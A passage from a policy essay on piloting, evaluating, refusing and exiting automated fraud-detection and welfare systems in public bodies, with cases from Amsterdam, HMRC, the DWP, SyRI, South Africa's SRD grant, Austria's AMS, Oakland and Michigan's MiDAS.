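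His decision returned the city to a process that it had found to be biased, and the city has repeatedly postponed a promised report on bias among its staff. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, described the outcome as "a bit like no decision". He has a point. The city was right to stop a model that increased investigations and found little more, but it cannot say whether applicants are better off with the caseworkers.

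### The British pilot and what came after it

HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, also pays child benefit. Parents who move abroad usually lose their entitlement, and some do not report the move. HMRC arranged to match its records with the Home Office's data on international flights. The law that allowed this data sharing required a pilot, which HMRC ran from March to December 2024. *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), an investigation by the National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog, describes what followed.

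In the pilot, HMRC sent the Home Office the details of 200,000 randomly chosen claimants and got back those who seemed to have been out of the country for at least 12 weeks. Experienced staff then checked the payroll tax system (PAYE) for signs that these people were still working in the UK, which removed 12% of the matches. HMRC opened enquiries into the remaining 3,656 claimants and immediately suspended their payments while the claimants gathered proof that they lived in the UK. It found 61% of them ineligible, a higher rate than in its other child benefit checks, and estimated that the pilot had prevented about £15 million in incorrect payments.

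At a workshop in May 2025, staff moved the PAYE check to the end of the process. The experienced officers HMRC had planned to use were not available, and HMRC thought the check was too complicated for the temporary staff who replaced them. The workshop also approved a form with 73 questions instead of 14 for people who had travelled to most European countries. Meanwhile, the Home Office's search had grown from one year to five. Nobody had planned this, and HMRC noticed only after the rollout had begun.

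A cross-government board that oversees such data sharing gave its final approval in July based on evidence from the earlier process, without knowing that the process had changed. HMRC regarded the changes as internal matters outside the board's remit, though the board has since said it would expect to hear of major changes.

Between August and October 2025, HMRC suspended payments to 23,794 claimants. Some had cancelled trips that the data recorded as departures, and others had flown out and come home by ferry or train. Many parents in Northern Ireland had returned through Dublin and across the land border. By 27 July 2026, according to a letter to parliament from HMRC's chief executive, Marks (2026), about 14,400 of the claimants had turned out to be eligible and 9,300 ineligible. In Northern Ireland, 744 of 826 were eligible.

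The National Audit Office's press release *HMRC must apply lessons from innovative attempts to reduce Child Benefit fraud* gives a lower figure of over 8,000 eligible claimants. This figure evidently leaves out 5,327 claimants whom HMRC cleared when it brought back a simpler version of the PAYE check that autumn.

Dropping the check was a mistake, but those 5,327 are only a little over a third of the eligible families. The others would probably have lost their payments even with the check in place, because HMRC suspended payments before asking families about their claims. It had done the same in the pilot, suspending payments to 1,411 eligible claimants, and saw the high rate of ineligible claims as a reason to continue. HMRC could have decided before the pilot to stop suspending payments immediately if more than, say, one claimant in five was eligible. Under that rule, it would have ended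 the practice after the pilot and kept the data matching.

HMRC eventually reached the same position. Since March 2026 it has given claimants a month to reply before suspending anything, restored the PAYE check and excluded Northern Ireland claimants who travelled to Ireland. It started with only 50 new enquiries a week. In almost half of the roughly 650 cases closed by late July, the claimant was ineligible, so the matching still finds many errors. The first rollout also saved an estimated £60 million. HMRC had a sound case for using the data, and a careful pilot of the process it meant to run would have strengthened that case.

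### Running staff and software side by side

In Amsterdam, having staff select cases in parallel with the model would have filled the gap in the evidence. In this design, caseworkers and the model each select from the same applications without seeing the other's choices. Investigators then examine every applicant whom either selected, without knowing which one made the selection. They also examine a small random sample of the rest to see what both missed.

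Suppose staff and the model each flag 112 of 1,600 applications (7%), and both flag 50 of the same ones. Investigators then have 174 people to examine instead of 112. The 50 shared cases cannot show whether staff or the model selects better, so the comparison rests on the 62 that only the model flagged and the 62 that only staff flagged. If investigators find errors in 31 of the model's cases and 25 of the staff's, the model looks better, but a difference of six could easily be luck. To be reasonably sure, the city would need at least 200 cases on each side that the other did not flag. That would require more than 5,000 applications, or about ten months at the pilot's pace.

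The twelve more months De Koning asked for were therefore a sensible length for a pilot, but they would have been much easier to defend if the city had worked out the length before the start. Because the request came as an extension, it looked as if the team was asking for another chance.

The drawback of this design is that some people face an investigation only because of the experiment. Amsterdam avoided this in its first test by having specialists re-examine the files without consequences for the people in them, although a file review may miss what an interview would find. A public body can also randomly assign cases to staff who see a score or to staff who don't, as the child protection trials did. This design is better when the body wants to know what happens to people afterwards, such as whether fewer children are injured, and when both groups are large enough.

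### Rules to fix before the start

HMRC's experience suggests that a pilot has to use the process, staff and letters that the body intends to use later. A body that changes any of these in a way that affects people should treat the new version as untested and begin again with small numbers. The roughly 2,000 enquiries that HMRC opened before it scaled up in mid-September 2025 could have served as such a stage. The first claimants had to reply within a month, and checking their replies before going further could have exposed the problem while it was still small.

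The no-go criteria should include a limit on harm that applies during the pilot as well as at the end. HMRC tracked ineligible claims and losses prevented, but had no direct measure of how claimants were affected. It realised around mid-October that it had to act, yet in the week beginning 20 October it opened 5,240 new enquiries, more than in any other week. A rule that halted new suspensions once a certain share of claimants had proved their eligibility would have applied without anyone having to make a new decision.

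Criteria for stopping a pilot need a named measure and a comparison with staff. If the criterion is "no unacceptable bias", the team still has to decide afterwards what is acceptable. The team can test a criterion such as "stop if the model wrongly flags women more often, relative to men, than caseworkers do on the same applications", provided the pilot is large enough to distinguish a real gap from chance.

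The evaluator should not belong to the team that runs the pilot, and should receive the raw results. Amsterdam tested its model more thoroughly than most cities do, but its analysts had not looked at whether applicants had children. Lighthouse Reports checked this and found that the model wrongly flagged parents more often. To comply with privacy law, the city ran Lighthouse's tests on its own data and shared only the totals. This requires some trust, and the city could not reproduce all of its earlier figures, but a similar arrangement would let outside evaluators elsewhere work with confidential records.

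The pilot needs a date on which the software stops unless someone with authority signs a decision to continue. Otherwise the trial becomes the normal way of working, as happened with Rotterdam's welfare model, which was still officially a pilot after four years. If the evaluation is late, the body goes back to the old process while it waits. If the system is good, its benefits stop too, but a short gap does less harm than running an unevaluated system for years. The prospect of a gap also gives a team that believes in its system a strong reason to finish the evaluation on time.

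### The test on Universal Credit

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) pays Universal Credit, the main benefit for people of working age. Its Targeted Case Reviews check whether claimants receive the right amount. A claimant whose claim is at risk of error may be getting too little, according to *Targeted Case Review*, a guide from the Welfare Benefits Unit, an advice organisation. In November 2026 it emerged that the department was testing an AI model that picks claims for these reviews. The department said that staff would make all the decisions, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026).

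In October the MP Ben Spencer asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation since 2023, and with what results for different groups. The department's answer, published as UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), gave no figures and stated that the department does not use such models to refer claims "directly for fraud investigation". That can be true even if models refer claims for review, since a review looks for any kind of error. But a claimant who has to send in bank statements may not notice much difference between a review and a fraud investigation.

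The argument for trying the model is good. The National Audit Office's *DWP begins to make headway tackling benefit fraud and error* reports that the reviews saved 11% more than the department had expected, although a smaller share of the reviewed claims than expected was incorrect. Choosing claims more accurately would spare some people with correct claims a review. Government Transformation's *DWP turns to tech to tackle benefit fraud* reports that an earlier DWP model, which looks for fraudulent requests for advance payments, finds high-risk claims three times as effectively as manual sampling.

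That earlier model also gives reasons for caution. DWP told MPs that it had directly saved less than £5 million over three years by identifying about 7,000 requests that staff then rejected, or roughly £700 each at most. Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reports that the department's fairness analysis did not cover race or sex. The department promised to decide every quarter whether running the model was still "reasonable and proportionate". These regular decisions are useful, but the model keeps running between them, and *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?* (Trendall, 2026) reports that it was still in use about five years after its launch.

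For the new test, the department could fix and publish five things before it has results:

- *Comparison:* the model and the current method select from the same pool of claims, and reviewers do not know which of them picked a claim.
- *No-go criteria:* the test ends if the model's selections contain no more incorrect claims than the current method's, or if it wrongly selects any protected group more often, relative to others, than the current method does. Underpayments count as errors found.
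- *Evaluator:* analysts outside the team that runs the model receive all the results and publish a summary.
- *End date:* the department sets it from the number of reviews needed for a reliable comparison.
- *Default:* on that date selection returns to the current method, unless a named senior official signs a decision to continue.

Counting underpayments matters because the department has promised large savings from its work on fraud and error. If it judged the model by money recovered, finding a claimant who receives too little would count as a failure. The criterion on protected groups requires data on race, sex and disability, at least for a sample of claimants, because without that data the model could not fail the criterion, however biased it was.

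The department is well placed to meet most of these conditions. The National Audit Office's *DWP's approach to innovation* found that the department already tests new ideas on a small scale before expanding them, though it needs to apply good practice more consistently. The Stack's *Don't worry about machine learning bias, DWP tells concerned MPs* reports that Neil Couling, a director general at DWP, promised MPs that analysts from teams not running its models would oversee the fairness analyses. Stopping would also be fairly easy, because staff review the claims whichever method selects them.

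The department's most senior official, Peter Schofield, warned in the same hearing that publishing too much about its models could help fraudsters. That is a fair reason to keep the model's inputs and threshold secret. But the department could, without helping fraudsters, publish the end date, the size of the test and the error rate at which it would abandon the model.

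## Who outside the project can say no?

A pilot with strict no-go criteria still leaves the final decision to a body that may want the system. Courts, regulators and elected assemblies can refuse or stop a system without that body's consent, and the people affected can sometimes refuse its use in their own cases. These institutions differ in what they can order and how early they can act, and a government that loses can still appeal or change the law.

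### The ruling against SyRI

SyRI (*Systeem Risico Indicatie*, or system risk indication) let Dutch municipalities, the tax authority and other public bodies pool up to 17 categories of data about the residents of a "problem district" to look for benefit and tax fraud. A risk model gave points for suspicious signs, such as a welfare recipient having savings that the municipality did not know about, with more points for rarer signs. Analysts at the labour inspectorate checked everyone who scored above a cut-off and filed risk reports on those who still looked suspicious. A report could stay on a register for two years, and the person it concerned usually heard about it only if an investigation followed.

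OpenGlobalRights' *Landmark judgment from Netherlands on digital welfare states* reports that pilots ran for nearly a decade without a specific legal basis. Parliament then formalised them in law without meaningful debate, despite harsh criticism from the data protection authority.

In February 2020, The Hague District Court (2020) ruled that this law violated the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights. The judges accepted that the state had a pressing need to fight fraud, and held that it did not have to prove in advance that SyRI worked. They objected to the lack of safeguards, for two main reasons:

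- The state kept the model secret, even from the court, because it feared that people would adapt their behaviour. Nobody outside could check whether the signs were sound, or whether the model picked people out for being poor or having an immigrant background.
- Nobody independent checked beforehand whether a project needed all the data it combined. Each body judged only its own files. An advisory group looked at the projects, but its advice was not binding and its members came from bodies with an interest in catching fraud.

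The ruling left room for automated fraud detection. The court did not consider risk profiling unlawful in itself, and it left in force the general law under which the bodies share data. It dismissed the demands that the state disclose the model and destroy the data. It also left open the possibility that other legal safeguards might make up for secrecy. An independent body that inspects the model in confidence might be one such safeguard.

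The court did little to compare SyRI with the alternatives. The claimants argued that stricter checks when people apply would make the system unnecessary, but the judges found that the claimants had not supplied enough facts. The claimants therefore had to make the case for the alternative, although the state held most of the relevant figures. The judges also would not hear the claims of two writers because they could not show that SyRI had processed their data. Few people could have shown this, since the law did not require the state to tell them. The case still went ahead because Dutch law allows organisations to sue in the general interest.

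The government announced on 23 April 2020 that it would not appeal the ruling against SyRI. Within a week it sent parliament a bill on data sharing in partnerships between organisations. In a letter to the cabinet, Platform Burgerrechten's *Behandeling wetsvoorstel Wet Gegevensverwerking Samenwerkingsverbanden* (2020), the coalition that had fought SyRI objected that the bill set even fewer limits than the SyRI law. It also said the government had added four partnerships only after the Council of State had given its advice, so neither the Council nor the data protection authority could assess them. OpenGlobalRights called the court victory hollow while this "Super-SyRI" bill was pending.

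The final law is narrower than its critics feared. According to the Government of the Netherlands' *Entry into effect of the Data Processing by Partnerships Act* (2024), it applies from 1 March 2025 to four existing partnerships, which deal mainly with organised crime and money laundering. The government gazette, the Staatscourant (2024), explains that only one of them, which looks for criminal and unexplained wealth, may analyse data automatically. The gazette attributes many of the detailed rules to advice from the Council of State, the data protection authority and the national human rights institute. None of these advisers could veto the law, but their advice restricted it. Computable reports that people receive a notice when the partners exchange their data, which SyRI's law never required.

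### The South African grant checks

South Africa introduced the Social Relief of Distress grant in May 2020 for adults of working age who cannot support themselves. About 8 million people receive it, at R370 (US$23) a month. Applicants apply online, and software decides whether they are poor enough. It looks for their names in government databases, such as those for tax, student aid and unemployment insurance, and gets data from their banks on how much money came in that month. If deposits exceed R624, the applicant gets nothing.

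The bank check ignores the purpose of a deposit. An unemployed woman who received R700 from her brother for a relative's funeral would lose that month's grant. She could appeal, but the rules did not allow new evidence, so she could not explain the deposit.

Two campaigning organisations challenged the rules. In *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (2025), Judge Leonard Twala of the High Court accepted that the state needs safeguards against fraud. But both sides agreed that the databases were out of date, and the agency had called the bank check a blunt instrument in its own reports. The judge concluded that the government kept the checks in order to pay fewer people.

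His evidence on the government's motive is mixed. When the government restricted applications to the internet in April 2022 and made the bank check decisive, approvals fell from 10.9 million to 5.6 million within a month. But the government also lowered the income threshold from R595 to R350, so the fall doesn't show how many eligible people the software excluded. The government's argument that a fairer definition of income could cost R60 billion a year is stronger evidence, because it implies that officials knew how much the strict checks saved.

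The claimants had offered the judge a milder remedy for the bank check, under which the agency would ignore the results until it satisfied the court that it had fixed the faults. Twala instead declared the rules behind both checks invalid. This leaves only the applicant's own declaration and a questionnaire among the methods listed in the regulations. The ruling is hard to evade, but it would leave the agency without any independent check on income until the government writes new rules. Twala also ordered the agency to accept applications at its offices and new evidence on appeal.

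South African law comes closer than the SyRI case to making a government explain why it automated. Twala quoted *Mazibuko*, a 2009 judgment in which the Constitutional Court held that a government whose social policy is challenged must disclose the alternatives it considered and the reasons for its choice. Officials told him that in-person applications would be inefficient, but he was not convinced, partly because the government had already begun piloting an alternative to the online process. Mark Gaffley, a legal scholar, writes in Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026) that automated decisions are not inherently unlawful but need monitoring against constitutional standards.

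The High Court of South Africa (2025) gave the government leave to appeal in March 2025. An appeal normally suspends the order, and the agency was still checking bank accounts every month when the Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026. GroundUp's *Judges grill Treasury on SRD grant* reports that the state's lawyer predicted "administrative paralysis" if staff had to process the 15 million people on the system. The claimants' lawyer replied that the order only gives new applicants who cannot apply online another way to do so. This is a good answer to the concern about applications but not to the one about bank checks, because the agency would still need some way to notice that a recipient has found a job.

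The treasury warned that the ruling could cost R93 billion to R139 billion a year. That range depends on how far the government raises the grant and the income threshold, as Twala also ordered it to do, so it does not measure the cost of replacing the automated checks. The claimants' lawyer argued that a government that wants to pay fewer people should change the eligibility criteria openly.

By 25 November 2026 the appeal court had not ruled on the SRD grant. Damons (2026), in *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant*, reports that the treasury insisted on waiting for the judgment before the policy meant to replace the grant goes further. The government has meanwhile extended the grant to March 2028.

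### A regulator's stop order

A data protection regulator can act without a lawsuit, and sometimes before launch. In August 2020 Austria's data protection authority prohibited the public employment service, the AMS, from using a model that sorted jobseekers by their predicted chances of finding work. The AMS had tested the model and planned to use it nationwide from 1 January 2021. AMS advisers would have directed the most expensive support mainly to people with medium chances. The authority found that the AMS lacked a sufficient legal basis for this profiling.

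The AMS challenged the order in court, and the Federal Administrative Court overturned it that December. The authority appealed, and in December 2023 the Supreme Administrative Court set aside the ruling and sent the case back because the lower court had not established how far the score determined what advisers did. Two weeks earlier, the EU's Court of Justice had ruled in a case about the German credit agency Schufa that producing a score can itself count as an automated decision if the recipient relies heavily on it.

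The regulator's order came before the nationwide launch, much earlier in a system's life than the SyRI judgment. But almost three years after the planned launch, the courts still had not settled whether the order was lawful. The dispute also concerned legal powers and did not depend on whether the model chose better than the advisers. If a regulator objects only that a system lacks a legal basis, a government with a parliamentary majority can create one, as the Dutch government did for SyRI after years of pilots.

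### Bans and approval votes

Legislatures can refuse a type of system before anyone proposes one. Since February 2025 the EU's AI Act has banned several uses of AI. For example, a public body may not score people on their social behaviour or personal characteristics if the score leads to unfavourable treatment in an unrelated context. It also may not use a personal profile alone to predict that someone will commit a crime. The police generally may not use live facial recognition in public places, with exceptions such as searching for a kidnapping victim.

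These bans may affect some fraud models. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on the bans give the example of a welfare agency that estimates the likelihood of fraud from unrelated facts such as a spouse's nationality. But an ordinary fraud model built on relevant financial records remains allowed, and the Act does not cover software that only applies rules written by people, so it would not have covered Robodebt's averaging. Governments can agree to ban a few uses that almost everyone rejects, but a ban does not settle whether a particular benefits office should buy a particular model.

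Some US cities decide case by case whether their departments may acquire surveillance technology. In Oakland, California, the police and other city departments need the city council's approval. A Privacy Advisory Commission of residents reviews each proposal and makes a recommendation. The council may approve the proposal only after considering that recommendation and determining that the benefits to the community outweigh the costs and that civil rights are safeguarded. If the council does nothing, the department cannot acquire the technology. By 2021, 25 US jurisdictions had passed similar laws.

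Detroit's police department signed a contract for facial recognition in 2017 without public input or a council vote. After years of protest against the technology, the city passed a law in 2021 that requires a public hearing and a vote, but the police can avoid the vote in "exigent circumstances", which they define themselves. The European Law Institute's proposal is stricter about emergencies because it sets conditions that the authority has to meet. A council has much less control when the body that wants to use an exception also defines it.

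These laws cover surveillance, not benefits software, but a city could apply the same procedure to systems that select people for investigation. A vote on each proposal would also let the council compare the system with alternatives such as more staff or a simpler form, which a judge can rarely do.

### What consultation records leave out

Public bodies often consult the people a system will affect, but these people seldom have the power to refuse it. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (Pandey and Saxena, 2026) argues that the way agencies write up consultations makes refusal even less likely. An agency records what fits its categories, such as the number of meetings, concerns about data security or suggestions for the design. A demand not to deploy the system fits none of them, so the agency leaves it out or records it as one preference among many. Pandey and Saxena call this the "legibility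 trap" and think that better meetings will not solve it if the agency has fixed the categories beforehand.

They read 22 documents about three cases, including contracts, evaluations, meeting records and ordinances. For each document they noted who speaks, how it describes the public's contribution and the decision, and where community voices appear. They also looked for points residents had made elsewhere that were missing from the official text.

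In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a tool has scored families for the risk of child maltreatment since 2016. The county says in its information sheet that community engagement is a priority, and mentions six project-specific meetings. But the people it consulted were staff, service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and a judge. None of the documents shows that families whose records feed the tool took part. Other researchers had found that such families objected to treating poverty as a sign of danger to a child, but no official document records that objection, even as one the county considered and rejected.

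The evidence from Detroit is weaker. At a council meeting in September 2020, the activist Tawana Petty objected that the city was using racially biased technology on Black residents while mostly white cities were banning it. The council extended the contract, and one member argued that victims of crime wanted every possible tool. Pandey and Saxena think this response treated a structural criticism as one preference competing with another. However, Petty objected in public and the council voted on the contract. Its decision may have been a bad one, but elected members can hear a demand and still reject it.

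Pandey and Saxena say that Oakland partly escaped the trap, for four reasons. Its law already allowed a binding refusal before any particular consultation began. The commission is independent of the police, the burden of proof is on the department that wants the technology, and departments must report on its use every year. Residents won these powers through political campaigning.

A formal right to review a system is of little use if the reviewers cannot get the facts. In 2021 a campaign group, Secure Justice, sued and argued that the police and the city attorney had withheld documents that the commission had asked for. The commission had nine volunteer members and no full-time staff.

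Pandey and Saxena studied three American cases, chosen because they differ, so their findings cannot show how common the trap is. Two researchers judged what was missing from the records and settled disagreements by discussion, without measuring how often they had agreed. The cases also involve different technologies. Oakland gave residents more legal power, but Pandey and Saxena do not compare how many proposals each place rejected, so that power may or may not have led to better decisions.

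They accept that a single case of consultation binding an agency without outside legal authority would refute their argument, and they found none in the literature they reviewed. Amsterdam fits their argument fairly well, since the city accepted its Participation Council's changes to Smart Check but not the council's request to end the experiment.

One of their recommendations, requiring agencies to publish demands not to deploy a system and any dissenting testimony, would be easy to adopt. A benefits office could list each demand in its consultation report and answer it with reasons. This would not give anyone a veto, but council members and judges could see that people had asked for the project to end.

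### The right to a human decision

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, lets individuals refuse some automated decisions. It generally prohibits decisions made entirely by software if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, unless a law authorises the decision, a contract requires it or the person explicitly consents. Even then, the person usually has the right to have a human review the decision. The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxed this prohibition. It lets software make most of these decisions if the public body tells people about the decision, lets them comment on it and contest it, and provides a human review on request. Stricter rules still apply to sensitive data such as health records.

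Both laws cover only decisions made without meaningful human involvement, which excludes many harmful systems. In the Dutch childcare scandal, officials made the damaging decisions after a model had chosen whom to check. The SyRI judges agreed that a risk report significantly affected people, but they did not decide whether it counted as an automated decision. The Schufa ruling makes it harder for a body to cite an official's signature as human involvement if the official nearly always follows the score.

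A personal right to a human decision also leaves the system running for everyone else. If one in ten of the 433,000 people given unlawful Robodebt debts had used such a right, officers working at their old pace of 20,000 files a year would have needed more than two years to handle the 43,300 requests. The other 390,000 people would still have had their debts, whereas the court declaration against income averaging protected them too.

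People who use such a right are also likely to be those who know about it and have time to write. If the software decides within two days and an official takes eleven weeks, someone who needs money for food may accept the software even if they don't trust it, and an agency could easily mistake this for consent.

The personal right has an advantage over a collective refusal because it lets people choose. An applicant with a simple case may prefer a quick automated yes, and a ban would take that away to protect someone with a complicated case. Where the software grants some applications and passes the rest to officials, a personal right is probably enough. It is not enough where the software selects people for investigation, since they may not know it has selected them.

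### Late vetoes and useful systems

The table compares these routes by when they become available, what they can achieve and what happened next.

| Who refuses | When they can act | What they can stop | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch court, SyRI | After launch, once organisations sued | The law behind the system | No appeal, but a new data-sharing bill within a week |
| South African court, grant checks | After launch | The rules behind the checks | An appeal, and the checks continue |
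| Austrian regulator | Before nationwide launch | Use of the model | Over three years of litigation |
| EU legislature | Before anyone proposes a system | A whole type of use | Bans with exceptions for the police |
| Oakland's council | Before purchase | The purchase or use | A lawsuit over withheld documents |
| People consulted | Whenever the agency asks | Nothing | Allegheny reported the number of meetings |
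| Individual | Usually after the decision | The automated decision in their own case | The UK replaced most of the ban with safeguards |

Outside vetoes can come late. In South Africa, the claimants went to court 15 months after the 2022 rules took effect, and the judgment took another 18 months. The checks were still running 19 months after that. Judges usually can't rule on a system until it exists, and they often need evidence that it has harmed someone. Faster courts would help, and so would orders that protect claimants during an appeal. But the delay is mostly a reason to add a vote before purchase and keep the courts for problems the vote misses.

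The other complaint is that outsiders may block systems that would have helped, such as the child protection scores that reduced injuries to children in trials. If the parents scored by such a tool could veto it, they might do so for understandable reasons, but the children it would protect don't take part in consultations. This is a reason to give the binding vote to a council that has to consider both groups. Oakland's law lets the council approve any system whose benefits outweigh its costs, so a good system can still be approved.

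Too many vetoes would also block good systems. If four outside bodies each wrongly blocked 5% of good systems, and their mistakes were unrelated, together they would block about 19%. The 5% is invented, but the total rises with every body whose approval a project needs. One well-staffed reviewer who sees the test results and the comparison with the existing process would probably make fewer mistakes than several who see only a summary.

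The effect of a refusal also depends on whether the system can come back. The court in The Hague rejected the SyRI law "in its current form", so the government could have tried again with an independent review and a model that outsiders could check. The milder order the South African claimants proposed would likewise have let the bank check return once the agency had repaired it. Refusals with stated conditions like these do little harm if the system turns out to be good. A permanent ban does more harm if it is mistaken, so legislatures should reserve it for uses that better data or software would not make acceptable.

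## What locks a public body into automation, and how can it keep a way out?

A public body can more easily obey a court or council order to stop using software if it can still do the work without it. Many bodies lose that ability gradually, through decisions made for other reasons. A finance ministry counts the savings, a buyer signs a five-year contract, and a manager doesn't replace the caseworkers who leave. Each decision may be sensible on its own, but together they can make stopping a bad system more expensive than keeping it.

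### Savings counted in advance

The Australian budget counted Robodebt's savings before the scheme started, which gave officials a figure to defend. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions has made a larger promise. In an October 2026 answer published by UK Parliament, it put its commitment at £14.6 billion of savings from work on fraud, error and debt by the end of 2030–31, before subtracting what the work costs.

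Besides AI, the sum covers up to 3,000 extra counter-fraud staff, reviews of Universal Credit and Pension Credit claims, new legal powers and prosecutions, but the department does not break it down. The AI model it is testing would only help to choose Universal Credit claims for review, and the reviews can continue without it, so the promise alone does not tie the department to the model. The department would be tied to it if the forecast already assumed that the model finds more errors per review, because dropping the model would then leave a gap in the budget.

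The Danish tax authority, SKAT, began to modernise its computer systems in 2004 and expected to save 905 staff-years of work. It had saved 190 by the time the national audit office, Rigsrevisionen, assessed the project in its *Report on SKAT's (the Danish customs and tax administration) system modernization project* (2015). The work had cost about 1.5 billion kroner, almost three times the plan, and SKAT had measured the results of only two of the five systems it had fully launched. EFI, a system for collecting debts owed to the state, was supposed to provide 315 of the missing staff-years.

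Meanwhile the government had been cutting SKAT's funding. That November, Rigsrevisionen concluded in its *Report on the financial management of the Ministry of Taxation* (2015) that the planned gains could no longer be achieved, because the ministry had decided to close EFI. Closing it was probably right, but SKAT now had neither the software nor the money to do the work another way.

A finance ministry can avoid this by deducting savings from a department's budget only after an evaluation has measured them against the baseline. Suppose officials expect a fraud model to save £10 million a year, and the pilot finds savings of £4 million. The ministry then cuts the department's budget by £4 million and doesn't cut the other £6 million until those savings are found. If it had cut the full £10 million beforehand, the department would have to make up the difference, and the easiest way would be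 to lower the model's threshold and flag more people.

A fixed date for the evaluation answers much of the usual objection to a treasury waiting for proof, especially if the treasury chooses the evaluator. The objection is that departments never volunteer to give money back, so the treasury may wait forever.

### Orders to adopt AI

Governments also press their agencies to use AI before anyone has proposed a particular system. In March 2025 the British prime minister, Keir Starmer, announced a rule that no civil servant should spend substantive time on a task that digital tools or AI could do better, faster and to the same standard. Read literally, the rule requires a comparison with the existing process, but in practice officials who want to keep doing the work by hand have to justify doing so. The White House memorandum of April 2025, which also contains the safeguards for high-impact AI,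 gave large federal agencies 180 days to write a strategy for removing barriers to their use of AI. An agency that has to list barriers to using AI has little reason to present a decision not to use it as a success.

According to *AI and the Public Sector* (Mackenzie-Gray Scott, 2026), a paper for the British campaign organisation Open Rights Group, the total value of the UK public sector's AI contracts grew by more than 800% between 2018 and 2025. There are now over 1,500 contracts, worth a reported £3.35 billion.

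For *Studying Up Public Sector AI*, Kawakami, Coston and colleagues (2024) asked 16 people at three US agencies, mostly leaders and developers, how their agencies decide about AI. The interviewees described the federal government, state courts and contracted companies as strong influences. One research worker complained that colleagues built tools more to meet the agency's own objectives, such as federal outcomes, than to help the people it served. Some interviewees also feared that lawyers would use a tool's output as evidence against the agency, which created pressure against using AI.

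Most of the leaders and developers in Kawakami and colleagues' study wanted more AI. They tended to treat frontline workers' objections as misunderstandings and described efforts to "convince" them. The workers had more specific worries, including the extra work of entering data consistently enough for a model to use. One director stopped a tool that scored reports of child maltreatment, doubting that it would have helped when child services became involved with the director's own family. The developers' manager thought this was a mistake because the tool would have rated the family as very low risk. The manager may have been right about the tool, but the agency could still refuse one. Only three of the 19 agencies contacted took part, so others may feel the pressure to automate differently.

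A government that wants faster progress could set a target that an agency can meet even if it decides not to automate. It might ask each agency to compare software with the alternatives for its ten slowest services and publish the results by the end of the year. An agency that automated four of those services and had good reasons not to automate the other six would meet the target in full.

### Free trials, updates and contracts

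Some AI enters a public body without anyone deciding to buy it. For *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (2024), Johnson, Silva and colleagues interviewed 19 employees of seven US cities and found that most of the cities' AI had not come through a formal tender. Cities examine purchases mainly according to price, and staff can buy cheap items with a government card. That works for pencils, but a free AI tool can do as much harm as an expensive one. In one city, an employee used a free transcription service that could have passed residents' information to the company behind it. By the time a free trial ends and the supplier starts charging, staff may also have arranged their work around the tool.

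Suppliers also added AI to software the cities already used, and some refused to let cities opt out. One city stopped paying for Zoom because it was uncomfortable with the AI notetaker. The city could do this because there are other video services, but several cities struggled to disable AI in office software that their staff needed every day.

Larger purchases do come with a contract, but cities had to sign it before they could try the system and rarely renegotiated it. Several employees regretted the terms once the harm appeared. One city was struggling to reach its supplier when it discovered that the contract entitled it to five support calls. Kawakami and colleagues describe a similar problem with a tool that rated road conditions. A council member noticed that its scores favoured some of the wealthiest neighbourhoods, and the supplier refused to explain them, saying the information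 was "proprietary".

Four kinds of terms would make it easier to leave:

- *Break points* are dates on which the body may end the contract without paying for the remaining years. The first should come after the pilot and before the wider rollout.
- *Termination rights* let the body leave at any time for stated reasons, such as a system that meets a no-go criterion, a supplier that withholds test results, or new AI features that the body has not approved.
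- *Data return* obliges the supplier to hand back the body's records in a format that other software can read, and then delete its copies. The records should include past decisions and the reasons for them, because people may still appeal.
- *Handover support* keeps the old system running at an agreed price while the body moves the work elsewhere.

The GovAI Coalition, a network of US local governments, offers a ready-made addendum that requires suppliers to remedy incidents and let governments monitor and audit performance. Most of the cities interviewed planned to adopt only parts of the coalition's templates. US federal purchasing rules exclude source code and algorithms from a standard category of technical data that the government receives (Hickok, 2022, *Public procurement of artificial intelligence systems*), so a public body that gets its records back may still be unable to reproduce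 how the software evaluated them.

Suppliers will charge for flexibility, but it can be worth the price. Suppose an office can license a system for €400,000 a year for five years, or pay 5% more for the right to leave after two. If it stays all five years, it pays an extra €100,000. If it leaves after two, it pays €840,000 instead of €2 million. The right to leave saves money on average if the chance that the office will want to use it is above about 8%, and few offices could justify a lower estimate for a system they have never tested.

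Good terms help only if someone has the authority to use them. Johnson and colleagues interviewed an IT director whose city required her approval for AI purchases. She refused one purchase because the supplier called basic performance figures proprietary. In other cities the reviewers had no such authority, and many purchases went ahead even though the supplier had failed to meet the city's standards. Another city sends everything it acquires through a central review, including gifts, so free tools are reviewed too.

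### Michigan after the caseworkers left

Michigan's unemployment agency had reasons to automate. By 2010 the state owed the federal government almost $4 billion for benefits paid during the recession. Auditors told the agency that its staff were too hesitant to accuse claimants of fraud, which might have cost $158 million to $278 million over three years. In 2013 the agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which decided by itself whether a claimant had committed fraud.

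The agency had lost much of its staff the year before, which left far fewer people to notice MiDAS's errors. Wyant (2012) reported in *Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency set to layoff 432 employees* that the cuts would save about $35 million a year and leave some 800 people. The state did not attribute the cuts to software. CNNMoney's *Michigan to lay off 400 unemployment workers* (2012) explains that federal funding for the work falls when unemployment does. Service was already poor, and the agency answered fewer than one in ten of the million or more calls it received that August.

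MiDAS had some of the same flaws as Robodebt. One electrician earned $9,407 early in a quarter, then lost his job and earned nothing for the rest of it. According to the lawsuit he joined, the software spread the money over all 13 weeks, as if he had earned about $724 in each. A lawyer for claimants said that people who ticked "I needed the money" when a form asked why they were entitled to benefits were automatically treated as fraudsters. The agency typically added a penalty of four times the disputed sum. Bridge Magazine, a Michigan news outlet, reports that fraud cases rose from 7,164 in 2013 to 23,385 in 2014.

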